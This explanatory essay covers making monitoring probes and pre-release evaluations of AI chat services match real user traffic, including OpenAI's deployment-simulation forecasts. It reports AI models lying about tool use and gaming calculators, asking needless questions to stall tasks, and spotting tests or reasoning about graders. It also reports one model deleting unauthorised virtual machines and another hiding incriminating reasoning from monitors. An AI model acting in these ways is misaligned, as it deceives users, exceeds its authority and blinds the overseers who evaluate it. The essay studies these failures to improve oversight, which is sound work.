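The sender's account is one of many things that can make a system treat a probe differently. The company with the chat assistant should therefore start by listing every feature of a request that the system could respond to, and how its 200 prompts differ from users' requests on each one.

| What the system could respond to | The 200 prompts | A closer match |
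|---|---|---|
| Wording | Short and tidy, written by staff | Users' own messages, typing errors included |
| History | None | The whole conversation up to that message |
| Session age | Always new | Some sessions that began an hour, a day or a week ago |
| Account | One test account | Many accounts with different ages, plans and settings |
| Client | A script | The public phone and desktop apps |
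| Route | From one data centre | From the countries and networks that users connect from |
| Load | All at the same minute of the hour | At random times, with more when users are busiest |
| Cache state | The same prompts each hour, so replies may be stored | New and repeated requests in the users' proportions |
| Files and tools | None | Similar files, and tools that work |

Many of these differences will not matter, but it is hard to predict which ones. The 2026 fault in Claude Code depended on how long a session had been idle and on a display setting, and few engineers would have listed the display setting as a difference to check.

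### Take whole requests from the logs

Matching each row of the table separately can produce a mix of probes very different from real traffic. Suppose 60% of users' requests come from phones, 30% include a document, and users attach documents only on desktop computers. If the company makes 60% of its probes phone requests and independently attaches documents to 30% of them all, both shares are correct, but 18% of the probes are phone requests with a document, which no user sends, and only 12% are desktop requests with a document, instead of 30%. The total variation distance between the two mixes is 0.36.

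Sampling complete requests from the logs avoids this, because each request has its own combination of length, device, history and files. The company should sample messages rather than conversations. Suppose 90 of every 100 conversations have one message from the user and the other ten have eleven each. The long conversations are then 10% of the total but contain 55% of the messages (110 of 200). In their simulations at OpenAI, Williams and colleagues pick users' messages at random, keep the conversation up to that point and drop everything after it.

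Requests taken from the logs have no recorded right answer. The company can have a judge model or a person mark the reply, or it can put its own question into a real context. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a method of the second kind, called LURE, which replays a real session of a model working with tools and adds the test request at the end. For example, the company could replay a long conversation about a lease and then ask which month the tenancy starts. This question has a definite right answer and still tests whether the assistant can use a long history. The added question has to suit the conversation, though, or it will itself be a sign of a test.

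### Reproduce the state, including the waiting

Pasting an old conversation into a new session reproduces the words but not the state of the servers. Nothing is in the cache, and the load balancer treats the request as a new arrival.

Request routing can give probes systematically better conditions than users. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection assigned tasks to the servers running its model during training. A new task went to the healthy server with the fewest active requests, and later steps returned to the same server because its cache already held the earlier ones. If a chat service follows the same rule, a probe that always opens a new conversation always goes to the least busy server. A user on the twelfth message stays with a server that was the least busy when the conversation began but may be overloaded now.

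The only sure way to test older sessions is to open them in advance and let them age. The company can open a few sessions every hour, leave them idle, and come back to some after an hour and others after a day or a week. If 10% of users' requests come from sessions that have been idle for over an hour, 20 of each hour's 200 probes should too. After the first week, the company will always have sessions of each of these ages ready.

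The probes should then go through the same software as users' requests. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* runs the model inside the real deployment software, whereas earlier work imitated that software's instructions and tools. For the chat assistant, this means sending probes through the public app from outside the company's network instead of calling the model directly.

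### When a label changes the route

Probes need a label so that the company can keep them out of its bills, usage statistics and training data. But if the label reaches the component under test, that component may treat probes differently from real requests. This happened with the car marketplace's probe, where the parameter that kept it out of the sales statistics also switched off part of the site.

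Traceroute, a program that maps the route from one computer to another across the internet, is a clear example. Each packet carries a counter that every router on the way reduces by one. The router where the counter reaches zero discards the packet and returns an error message with its own address. Traceroute sends packets with counters starting at one, two, three and so on, which lets it collect the routers' addresses in order.

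Traceroute puts a different number in each packet so that it can match each error message with the packet that caused it. The error message returns only the packet's first 28 bytes, so the number has to be near the front. The classic version usually puts it in the destination port, a field that normally indicates which program should receive the packet. But many routers that share traffic among several paths use that field to choose the path, so that all the packets of one connection stay together. Traceroute's numbering makes its packets look like separate connections, so these routers spread them over different paths.

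Suppose a router splits traffic evenly between two paths. If the seventh packet takes one path and the eighth takes the other, the map will show a link between two routers that aren't connected. With one packet per step, this happens half the time. If one path is a step longer, the same router may also reply twice in a row, which looks like a loop.

Augustin, Cuvellier and colleagues (2006), in *Avoiding traceroute anomalies with Paris traceroute*, presented a version of traceroute that keeps constant the fields routers use to choose a path. Viger, Augustin and colleagues (2009) explain the method at greater length in *Detection, Understanding, and Prevention of Traceroute Measurement Artifacts*. They first changed one field at a time in packets sent through real routers to find out which fields affected the path. They then moved the number that identifies each probe to the checksum, a field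 that lets the receiver detect damaged packets and that the routers did not use to choose a path. A wrong checksum would make the packet look damaged, so the program adjusts the packet's contents to make that number the correct checksum.

Viger and colleagues avoided putting a label in a packet's options section because routers typically handle packets with options in different code, which may forward them differently.

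For 74 days in 2006, the researchers ran classic traceroute and Paris traceroute from a laboratory in Paris to 5,000 addresses. Loops appeared in just over 4.35% of the routes that classic traceroute reported. Paris traceroute eliminated 89.8% of the loops when each combination of router and destination was counted once, and 79.9% when every appearance was counted. The second figure is lower because some of the remaining loops appeared nearly every time and had other causes. All the measurements started from one place, and the researchers warn that the percentages may differ elsewhere. The method also can't help when a router chooses a path for each packet regardless of the packet's connection.

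### Labelling the chat assistant's probes

The chat company can keep its label out of the request. Each probe gets a random request number, as every user's request does, and the scheduler records that number on a private list. Every night a program removes the listed requests from the usage statistics and from the logs that may become training data. The load balancer, the filters and the model never receive the list. Live dashboards include the probes until the program has run, which hardly matters for a busy service but could matter for one with ten requests an hour.

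Test accounts also need to be billed like ordinary accounts. A special free plan would identify them as tests, and paying customers may get faster servers. The company can buy ordinary subscriptions for its test accounts, which also tests the billing system, and correct its financial records afterwards.

Probes can also be identifiable by accident. The test accounts may all have been created on the same afternoon, connect from one address, or send requests exactly on the hour, and an abuse filter might slow them down for any of these reasons. Spreading the probes over many accounts and random times helps. Paris traceroute keeps the header fields that routers use to choose a path constant during one trace, then changes them for the next. A chat probe should similarly keep one identity throughout a conversation and use a different one for the next, so that sticky routing doesn't send all the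 probes to one server.

To find out whether a label matters, the company can send the same 2,000 requests from the labelled test account and from an ordinary-looking one. If 20 requests fail from the labelled account and 60 fail from the other, chance would typically shift the difference of 40 by only about nine, so the account almost certainly affects the result.

### Wehe's recorded traffic and its control

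Wehe, a phone app that tests whether internet providers slow down particular services, uses paired comparisons of this kind on a large scale. Earlier tools often sent simulated traffic. According to *A Large-Scale Analysis of Deployed Traffic Differentiation Practices* (Li, Akhavan Niaki and colleagues, 2019), such traffic often fails to trigger providers' rules, because their equipment looks for keywords that only the real app's traffic contains.

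The Wehe team therefore recorded the traffic of real apps such as YouTube, Netflix and Skype. The user's phone and a Wehe server replay a recording with the original packet sizes and timing, then do it again with every bit flipped. The flipped copy serves as the control because it puts the same load on the network, but equipment that searches for keywords can't recognise it. If the original is consistently slower, the provider is probably slowing that app.

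The app plays the two versions in random order, in case the network's treatment of one affects the next. The team chose reversed bits over random ones because earlier work had found that random data could itself trigger special treatment. The app reports a difference only if it is statistically significant, amounts to at least 10% of the average speed, and appears again in a second pair of replays.

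Between January 2018 and January 2019, 126,249 people ran 1,045,413 tests. The team had enough data to judge 144 providers and identified 30 in seven countries that slowed particular apps. Volunteers chose when and where to run the tests, and more than 60% of the tests came from the United States, so these figures don't show how common the practice is worldwide.

Even a replay of real traffic can differ from the original in ways that affect the result. Wehe replays its recordings against its own server, so it can't detect a provider that slows traffic based on the address it comes from. The replay also doesn't lower the picture quality on a slow connection, as a real video app would.

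Khandkar and Hanawal (2021), in *Challenges in Net Neutrality Violation Detection*, built a client and server that imitate Wehe and put a commercial traffic shaper, a device that identifies and limits traffic, between them. The device recognised YouTube in an ordinary browser but classed replayed YouTube traffic as general encrypted traffic. Such devices mainly rely on the server's name, which a browser sends unencrypted at the start of a secure connection. When the researchers added that name to the replay, the device recognised the replayed traffic as YouTube.

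This was one device. Wehe had detected slowing of encrypted video services on real networks, so some providers' equipment must recognise its replays. But where Wehe detects no slowing, the provider's equipment may have failed to recognise the replay. The chat company faces the same uncertainty when its replayed requests all pass.

Khandkar and Hanawal also found a fault in the control. The original and reversed versions ran at similar speeds on a quiet network, but their speeds differed when other services were streaming at the same time. Two copies of the original still performed alike under those conditions. The company should therefore send some requests twice, unchanged. If identical requests differ from each other as much as they differ from altered ones, the alteration may have had no effect.

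### Side effects and consent

Replaying a user's request can affect real people. If a user asked the assistant to email a landlord, a probe that replays the request every hour must not email that landlord. For live probes, the company can give each test account its own mailbox, calendar and files, and replace every recipient with an address the company controls. The assistant then uses the real tools, and the effects stay inside the test accounts. Where that is impossible, as with a purchase from an outside shop, the probe has to stop before the last step, and the company should record that step as untested.

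The danger is greater with a model that the company hasn't released yet. Williams and colleagues point out that letting such a model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, so they had another model imitate the tools' responses.

Probes can also change the system they measure. If the assistant remembers earlier conversations, a morning probe becomes part of the history for the afternoon probe. To prevent this, the company can restore each account to a saved state before the next run. Probes also put load on the servers and fill caches. At 200 requests an hour this hardly affects a large service, but a probe that repeats a user's question every hour may keep the answer in the cache and make the service look faster than it would be without the probe.

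Using people's conversations raises questions of privacy and consent. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues report that they used only ChatGPT conversations from users who allow their data to improve OpenAI's models, and automatically removed account details and other identifying information. They also excluded temporary chats, business accounts, staff, API requests and, for technical reasons, every conversation with an attached file. They note that their results best represent the remaining traffic.

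These restrictions protect users but also change the mix of requests. If the chat company excluded requests with attachments, and 30% of its users' requests had one, the distance between its probes and the real traffic would be at least 0.3, however accurately it replayed the rest. People who refuse consent may also ask about more sensitive subjects than people who give it. If its privacy terms allow, the company can measure how common each broad type of request is among all users, without anyone reading the conversations, and write artificial requests for any types missing from the consenting sample.

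Removing personal details can make a probe look less like real traffic. A letter with blanks in place of names is an unusual request, so invented names and addresses of about the same length are better. Some operators avoid users' data entirely. Wehe's team made its own recordings, so they contain nothing about the people who run the tests. Souly and colleagues used their own institute's coding sessions. The chat company could ask its staff to volunteer their conversations, although staff probably use the assistant differently from customers.

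### Copying live requests to a second system

An operator can also copy requests as they arrive, which engineers call mirroring or shadowing. The live system answers the user as usual, and a second system receives the copy. A program compares the two answers, then discards the one from the second system. The second system might run a new version of the software, or the same version on different machines.

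Mirroring matches the wording, mix and timing of real traffic almost exactly, and it includes new kinds of request as soon as users send them. It matches state less well. Suppose a user asks for a hotel in Rome. The live assistant asks for the dates, while the copy recommends a hotel. The user's next message gives the dates, which doesn't respond to the copy's recommendation. To keep the conversation coherent, the operator has to send the live assistant's replies along with each new message, so the test covers only one reply at a time and can't show how users would have reacted to the copy.

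Each machine in the second system should also be as busy as a live one. If the company copies 1% of its traffic, the second system should be about 1% of the live system's size. A full-size system would sit nearly idle and might never show a fault like Anthropic's compiler fault, which depended on how many requests a chip was processing together.

The copy that receives mirrored traffic must not repeat the live system's actions, or a landlord gets the same email twice and a customer pays twice. The copy can be given the results that the live system's tools returned, but these don't help if it calls a different tool. Mirroring also sends private messages to a second system, often before anyone can check them for personal details, so the copy needs the same protection as the live system, and users' consent has to cover this use of their messages.

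Finally, the results describe the copy rather than the live system. If a live server has a faulty chip, the copy will still work correctly. The fault shows up only as a difference between the two systems' answers, and two language models often answer the same request differently even when both are working correctly.

### Testing the match with a discriminator

Once the company has built its new probes, it can mix them with real requests and ask a discriminator, either a person or a program, to tell which are which. The result is exactly related to the total variation distance between the probes and the real requests.

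Suppose the discriminator sees one item at a time, and half of the items are probes. Let h be the share of probes that it flags as probes and f the share of real requests that it wrongly flags. It is right about a share h of the probes and 1 − f of the real requests, so its accuracy is

½h + ½(1 − f) = ½ + ½(h − f).

Suppose a discriminator flags probes with probability h and real requests with probability f. The difference h − f can't exceed the total variation distance (TV) between the two groups, because TV is the largest difference in probability that any event can have between them. The best possible discriminator flags exactly those items that are more common among probes than among real requests. Its h − f equals TV, and its accuracy is ½ + TV/2.

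The best discriminator is right 50% of the time when the two groups are identical and 100% of the time when they don't overlap. An actual discriminator may be worse than the best one, so its h − f is only a lower bound on the distance.

Williams and colleagues supply some figures for this. They asked GPT-5.2 to label real ChatGPT conversations, traditional tests and replayed conversations.

| What GPT-5.2 compared with real conversations | Flagged as tests (h) | Real ones flagged (f) | Accuracy with equal numbers | The distance is at least |
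|---|---|---|---|---|
| The traditional test set with the lowest flag rate | 98.9% | 5.38% | 96.8% | 0.935 |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 5.38% | 49.9% | 0.003 |

The first row is strong evidence of a mismatch, because the distance is at least 0.935, apart from sampling error. In the second row, GPT-5.2 did very slightly worse than guessing, and reversing its answers gives the lower bound of 0.003. With over 200,000 conversations in each group, even this difference is about four standard errors, so the two groups probably aren't quite identical.

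Raw accuracy can mislead when probes and real requests are unequal in number. If 95% of the items are real, a discriminator that always answers "real" is right 95% of the time even though it can't tell them apart. Reporting the two flag rates, h and f, is safer because both would be zero in this case.

The formula also doesn't apply to a test that shows a probe and a real request side by side, because the discriminator has two chances to spot a difference. If half of the probes contain a phrase that users never write, and half of the real requests contain a typing error that probes never have, the distance is 0.5 and the best accuracy with single items is 75%. With a pair, the discriminator has to guess only when both signs are missing, which happens a quarter of the time, so it is right 87.5% of the time. An accuracy of a on pairs shows that the distance is at least 1 − √(2 − 2a). Souly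 and colleagues' best model picked the simulated session from a pair 62% of the time, which implies a distance of at least 0.13. The formula for single items would have given 0.24.

### When the discriminator can't tell them apart

A result like the one in the table's second row is compatible with any distance from 0.003 to 1. GPT-5.2 may have missed differences that another discriminator would find. It was also judging whether a conversation looked like a test, and a conversation can look entirely natural but still come from an unrepresentative sample.

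Suppose every one of the chat company's new probes is a genuine request from last month, but none has a document attached, while 30% of users' requests do. No single probe looks artificial, and a language model might flag 5% of the probes and 5% of the users' requests. A rule that flags every request without a document as a probe would flag all the probes and 70% of the real requests. Its accuracy would be 65%, which would prove that the distance is at least 0.3. A language model can't learn this rule without examples from both groups, so the company should train a classifier to tell them apart, as some drift monitors do.

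A discriminator that reads only the text also can't detect differences involving the server, the queue or the cache. To detect those, the company can train a second classifier on its server records. If all the probes open new sessions and only 40% of users' requests do, flagging every new session gives h = 100% and f = 40%, so the distance is at least 0.6 even if the wording matches perfectly.

A classifier can also distinguish probes from real traffic for reasons that don't matter. If it is given account numbers, it will soon separate the two perfectly, but this is harmless if nothing in the service responds to an account number. If it is given whole transcripts, it may rely on which model wrote the replies and ignore the requests. The company should remove such clues before training the classifier, then check which differences it still relies on and correct them in the probes.

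Sample size also limits the check. With 200 probes and 200 real requests, and about half of each flagged, chance typically moves h − f by five percentage points, so a distance of 0.05 would be very hard to detect.

Probes can miss rare failures even when they closely match real traffic. If 0.5% of users' requests are in a language that the probes never use, and the assistant fails all of them, the best possible discriminator would still tell probes from real requests only 50.25% of the time. Counting requests by language would reveal the gap, but only if someone thought to check language.

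A perfect match doesn't solve this either. Suppose the company draws 200 requests at random from the real traffic, and one request in 10,000 triggers a fault. There is a 98% chance that none of the 200 triggers it, in which case sending the same 200 every hour will miss the fault all month. If the company draws a new 200 each hour, about 14 of the month's 144,000 probes should trigger the fault. Fourteen failures spread over a month would not set off the 2% alarm, so the company would also have to look at each failure individually.

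## How well does replaying real conversations predict behaviour after release?

Requests can look exactly like real traffic and still produce a wrong forecast, so the best way to test a realistic sample is to predict a failure rate from it, release the model and count the failures. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4 at OpenAI in their study of deployment simulation. Most of their forecasts were close, but a few were badly wrong. On the main test they had chosen in advance, the forecasts did no better than assuming the new model would behave like the old one.

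### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and drop the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to the live service.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
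4. Add any new kinds to the list, settle the judge model's instructions for each kind, and count. The share of replies that the judge flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same judge with the same instructions on the new model's real conversations, and compare.

Because the judge doesn't change between steps 4 and 5, any difference in the rates should reflect a difference in the conversations. But the comparison can't reveal the judge's mistakes. If it misses half of all false claims both before and after release, the forecast looks perfect even though users see twice as many false claims as either figure shows. The judge in this study was GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI had checked the judge's instructions in earlier work, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may be imperfect.

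The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. It excludes all traffic from the coding assistant Codex, in addition to the exclusions described earlier, such as conversations with attached files. The forecasts therefore provide little evidence of how the model handles documents or long coding jobs.

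The judge looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly failures of honesty or effort, such as inventing a tool's result, claiming to work in the background, or asking needless questions instead of doing the task (which OpenAI calls "confirmation hacking").

### The three registered hypotheses

The researchers publicly registered three hypotheses before they looked at GPT-5.4's real conversations. They predicted that the simulation would forecast better than reusing the previous model's real rates of misbehaviour, and better than OpenAI's usual hard prompts, which come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. They also predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's replies.

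A forecast's score measures how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were right. With a forecast f and a real rate r, the score is −[r ln f + (1 − r) ln(1 − f)], and lower is better. This score gives most weight to common misbehaviour. The forecast was too low by a factor of 3.5 for extremist content and 2.5 for made-up facts. The second error still raises the score about 40 times as much, because made-up facts are much more common.

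The researchers compared two methods by averaging the differences between the methods' scores across categories. They then reversed the signs of these differences in every possible combination, about a million for 20 categories. The p-value is the share of combinations whose average favours the simulation at least as strongly as the observed average does.

| Forecasts | p-value against the previous model's rates | p-value against hard prompts |
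|---|---|---|
| Registered on 6 March 2026, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised on 20 April, after release but before the team saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after the team saw the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

OpenAI made only the forecasts in the first row entirely before release, and they did not significantly beat either alternative. By April the team had made the simulation more realistic, and it then beat the hard prompts with a p-value of 0.006. The researchers later found a programming error that had made the hard prompts look worse than they were, and correcting it raised the p-value to 0.047. That is still below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say that nobody should treat the result as confirmatory, because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

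The hard prompts were also a rather weak baseline, because the researchers turned scores on them into forecasts by fitting a line for each category to the results of just three earlier models. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the hard prompts about non-violent crime, so the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The real rate was 11.4, and the simulation had forecast 12.0.

The comparison with the previous model's rates depended heavily on one category, made-up facts. The team had recorded GPT-5.2's rate as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, and correcting this error accounts for the whole rise in the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66. Without that category, the average would have favoured the simulation. The p-value of 0.66 doesn't rule out a real advantage for the simulation, because a test dominated by a few common categories can easily miss one. But the study provides no good evidence that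 the simulation forecasts failure rates better overall than last month's figures, which any operator already has.

The third prediction held, and the audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. A fault in 0.003% of replies should appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, and the chance that it would appear fewer than ten times is about 0.5%. If there were up to ten such faults, the chance that at least one would appear fewer than ten times is at most 5%. This reasoning depends on the audit detecting every fault that appears at least ten times.

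The main evidence for that assumption is that the audit would have caught calculator hacking, the pretended web searches described earlier, before GPT-5.1's release. But this was an easy test, because the researchers already knew about the behaviour when they ran the audit, and it was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in the study. The audit might still miss a fault that appears only a dozen times.

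### Which forecasts came true

The individual forecasts are more informative than the averages. These rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless questions | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
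| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. Reusing the old rate would have missed the increase completely. However, the simulation predicted that calculator hacking would almost disappear, and its rate tripled too.

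Fifteen of the simulation's 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the real rate. The median error was a factor of about 1.5, almost the same as for the previous model's rates. The worst error was much smaller for the previous model's rates, at a factor of about 5 compared with 21 for the simulation.

Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates how good the forecasts are, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, and any method that predicts that made-up facts will be common and extremist content rare will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 when the previous model's rates are used as the forecast.

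### Will it get better or worse?

When deciding whether to release a model, an operator may care less about exact rates than about what will get worse. In the 13 cases where the rate of some forbidden content changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the right direction 12 times and the hard prompts 7 times. Three of the hard prompts' six errors were ties on extremist content, where every model scored perfectly and the prompts predicted no change. These ties reveal a real weakness, because a test that every model passes can't show that one of them is worse. But in the ten cases where both methods predicted a direction, the simulation was right nine times and the hard prompts seven, so the hard prompts were not as close to guessing as 7 out of 13 suggests.

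The 13 cases are also a favourable selection, since nobody knows until after release which rates will change a lot. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16 times. Another of the study's results has the same problem. The simulation's rates were closer to those seen after release than the previous model's were in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least half, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Using the previous model's rates as the prediction assumes no change, so it is bound to do badly in categories selected for having changed.

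An operator knows before release how large a change the simulation predicts. The published figures show a predicted change of at least half in 12 of the 27 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 10 of those 12, but the real change was at least half in only 7. So when a simulation predicts a big increase in some kind of misbehaviour, the operator should probably expect an increase, perhaps a smaller one, and investigate before release. The 27 cases cover only nine kinds of content over three releases, so the true success rate could be well above or below 10 in 12.

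### Why the worst errors came from the test environment

Williams and colleagues separated two sources of error, the use of old conversations and an imperfect test environment, and found that the environment caused most of the largest errors.

The errors multiply, so they can cancel. If using old conversations doubles a forecast and the environment halves it, the forecast is right by luck. For calculator hacking, the total error was a factor of 21. The old conversations can explain a factor of at most about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8.

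The researchers suspect the main cause was that they had generated the simulated replies with different software from the live service's, a problem they have since fixed. Replay is also difficult because tool results depend on the outside world. A web search in April doesn't return what it did in January, and the results may affect whether a model searches or misuses the browser. This may explain why one of the largest errors involved a browser, but the study doesn't trace the exact cause.

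Environment errors are easier to fix than changes in what users ask, and an operator can measure them before a release. The company with the chat assistant could replay last week's conversations with the model it already runs, then compare the failures with those its users had. If the replay shows 2 failures per 100,000 where users had 35, the company knows not to trust the replay for that kind of failure.

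### Replayed conversations rarely look like tests

Even in an accurate environment, a replay would be little help if the model recognised it as a test and behaved better. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.2 rewrite the final replies in its own real conversations, and compared these with conventional tests. They used separate copies of GPT-5.2 to look for three signs that the model knew it was being tested. The figures below are from Williams and colleagues.

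| Sign of awareness | Real traffic | Replayed conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy calls the conversation a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model writes that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model reasons about graders or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The conventional tests were easy to spot. The copies that judged them pointed to exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called "solution.py". When they mistook a real conversation for a test, it was often because a user was trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

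The highest figure in the second row, 26.8%, comes mostly from one set of about 6,000 conversations in which the model is invited to sabotage a safety test. In most of the other 14 sets in that group, the model mentioned a test in less than 3% of conversations. The two written signs were rarer in the replays than in real traffic. One possible reason is that real tools sometimes fail or return odd results, which can make a model suspicious, and the simulation may not have reproduced all of those failures.

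These figures are reassuring about ordinary chats, but GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In a real forecast, the new model continues conversations that an older model began, and it might detect that the earlier replies don't sound like its own. Limited evidence suggests that this didn't matter much for GPT-5.4. The forecast based on GPT-5.2's conversations was that GPT-5.4 would write that it was being tested 2.7 times per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 2.2.

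### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

A coding agent is harder to replay than a chat because it may use hundreds of tools in one job to read files, run programs and send requests over the network, and the results depend on files and services that have since changed. To address this, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools. They tested the method on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff that GPT-5.4 had originally handled, using GPT-5.5 to redo the final turn.

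A model that has to invent every result makes mistakes that are easy to notice. It might list files that don't exist, or forget a change that the agent made a minute earlier. The researchers gave the imitator four kinds of help:

- The record of the original session, so that it can repeat the real result when the new model runs the same command.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it can run many commands for real.
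- A searchable collection of results that tools returned in other sessions.
- Permission to read from network services, but not to change anything on them.

A discriminator based on GPT-5.4 then had to pick the real final turn from a pair, one real and one simulated, shown in random order. Without the extra help, it chose the simulated turn 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of extra help, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The original record also helps reproduce failures such as a dropped connection, which matters because unexpected failures often lead models to misbehave.

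That record is least useful when the new model does something very different from the old one, which is also when a new kind of misbehaviour seems most likely. The researchers improved the imitator over eight rounds against this discriminator, so a different discriminator may detect the imitations more reliably.

Later figures suggest that newer models may be better at telling simulated sessions from real ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with that model, reports that a discriminator based on GPT-5.4 picked the original session 52.5% of the time, so it mistook the simulated one for real in the other 47.5%. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the newer GPT-5.6 Sol made that mistake 42% of the time. The sessions and the simulated model also changed, so the better discriminator may not be the only reason for the drop. Either way, an operator would have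 to repeat this check with each new model.

How realistic a replay looks matters less than whether the agent misbehaves as often as it did in the original sessions. When GPT-5.4 redid its own coding sessions, its rates of misbehaviour matched those in the originals to within the margin of error.

### What happened at later releases

OpenAI has kept using the method, but outsiders have had few chances to check its forecasts. The GPT-5.5 report called the simulation "still experimental" and warned of sometimes significant biases. The simulation predicted more made-up facts, but OpenAI thought some of the increase might be false alarms caused by removing personal details from the conversations to protect privacy.

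When GPT-5.6 came out in July 2026, OpenAI said it could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts because the simulation had changed too much in between. The fifth step, which is meant to test the method's accuracy, therefore didn't happen for the first release after the study. OpenAI says it will prioritise such checks. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, likes the shift from hard prompts to real traffic but complains that changes in method make many results incompatible with earlier reports.

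In the report's check on the environment, GPT-5.5 rewrote replies in its own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Chance could explain most of the errors for forbidden content, but several of those for misaligned behaviour were too large to be due to chance. Calculator hacking did not appear in the simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol. It had also been almost absent from the simulation of GPT-5.4, yet the real rate was 21 times the simulated rate. The new result is therefore weak evidence unless the repaired simulation now reproduces that behaviour.

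OpenAI also now simulates both the new model and the old one and reports the difference, so that an error affecting both equally cancels out. For example, the simulation gave 37.6 harassment cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, a fall of 3%. Applying that fall to GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of 54.4 for GPT-5.4, much closer to its real rate of 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5.

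But the correction doesn't always help. For the nine kinds of forbidden content with published GPT-5.4 figures, it improves four forecasts, makes four worse and leaves one unchanged. It works when the simulation distorts the old and new models in the same way, but the simulation may distort a new model differently.

The best later evidence comes from coding. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take seriously unwanted actions, meaning ones that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. When OpenAI's staff started using the model, monitoring found increases of similar size. In one case, a user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so without asking it chose three others and ran a destructive clean-up on them. OpenAI made both the forecast and the check, and the report doesn't give the two increases as numbers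 in its text. Still, the prediction was correct for a much harder kind of work than chat.

In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the same report, Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors check for signs of misbehaviour. Some of the fall in flags could therefore be due to the monitors missing more misbehaviour. Astra also did better on other tests, including tests of whether it stays within its authorised task, so concealment probably doesn't explain the whole fall.

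### What old conversations leave out

The simulation replaces only one reply. A real user would answer the new model, which would answer back, and a small change of tone might grow over twenty messages. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve their forecasts. But some kinds of harm build up slowly. GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional reliance at three times the forecast rate, and it would be worth testing whether longer simulations make that forecast more accurate.

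Replaying conversations can also miss rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and it still uses hard prompts and deliberate attacks to look for rare, severe harm. Those prompts don't need to represent typical use to serve that purpose.

The study's four models also all belong to one OpenAI family, and OpenAI researchers ran the follow-up with public conversations too. The errors might be larger or smaller with another developer's users, tools and judge models. Outsiders can replay public chats, but these give less accurate forecasts, as described earlier, and only the developer can compare the results with its own real traffic.

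It is even harder to predict how an assistant will use new abilities. Suppose the company's next assistant can send email. Replaying old conversations might show that it sometimes emails a landlord when the user only wanted a draft. But the replays can't show how the assistant would handle a request to clear out an inbox, because nobody would have asked the old version to do that.

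## How many probes are needed, and when should they be sent?

OpenAI compared its forecasts with hundreds of thousands of real replies, enough to count failures that occur a few dozen times in 100,000. The company with the chat assistant sends only 200 probes an hour. Even if those probes matched real requests perfectly, an hour's batch would usually miss failures that rare by chance.

### What a clean run rules out

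Suppose each probe fails with probability p, independently of the others. All n probes then pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any p that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time, so the highest p left satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the highest p not ruled out is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three.

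After 200 clean probes, the failure rate could still be 1.5%. To show that at least 99.9% of requests succeed, the company would need 3,000 clean probes. It also has to count every hour, not just the clean ones, because a service that fails 1.5% of the time still has a clean hour about once a day.

The limit rises quickly when some probes fail. It is about 2.4% with one failure in 200 and about 4.5% with four, the most that can occur without triggering the company's 2% alarm.

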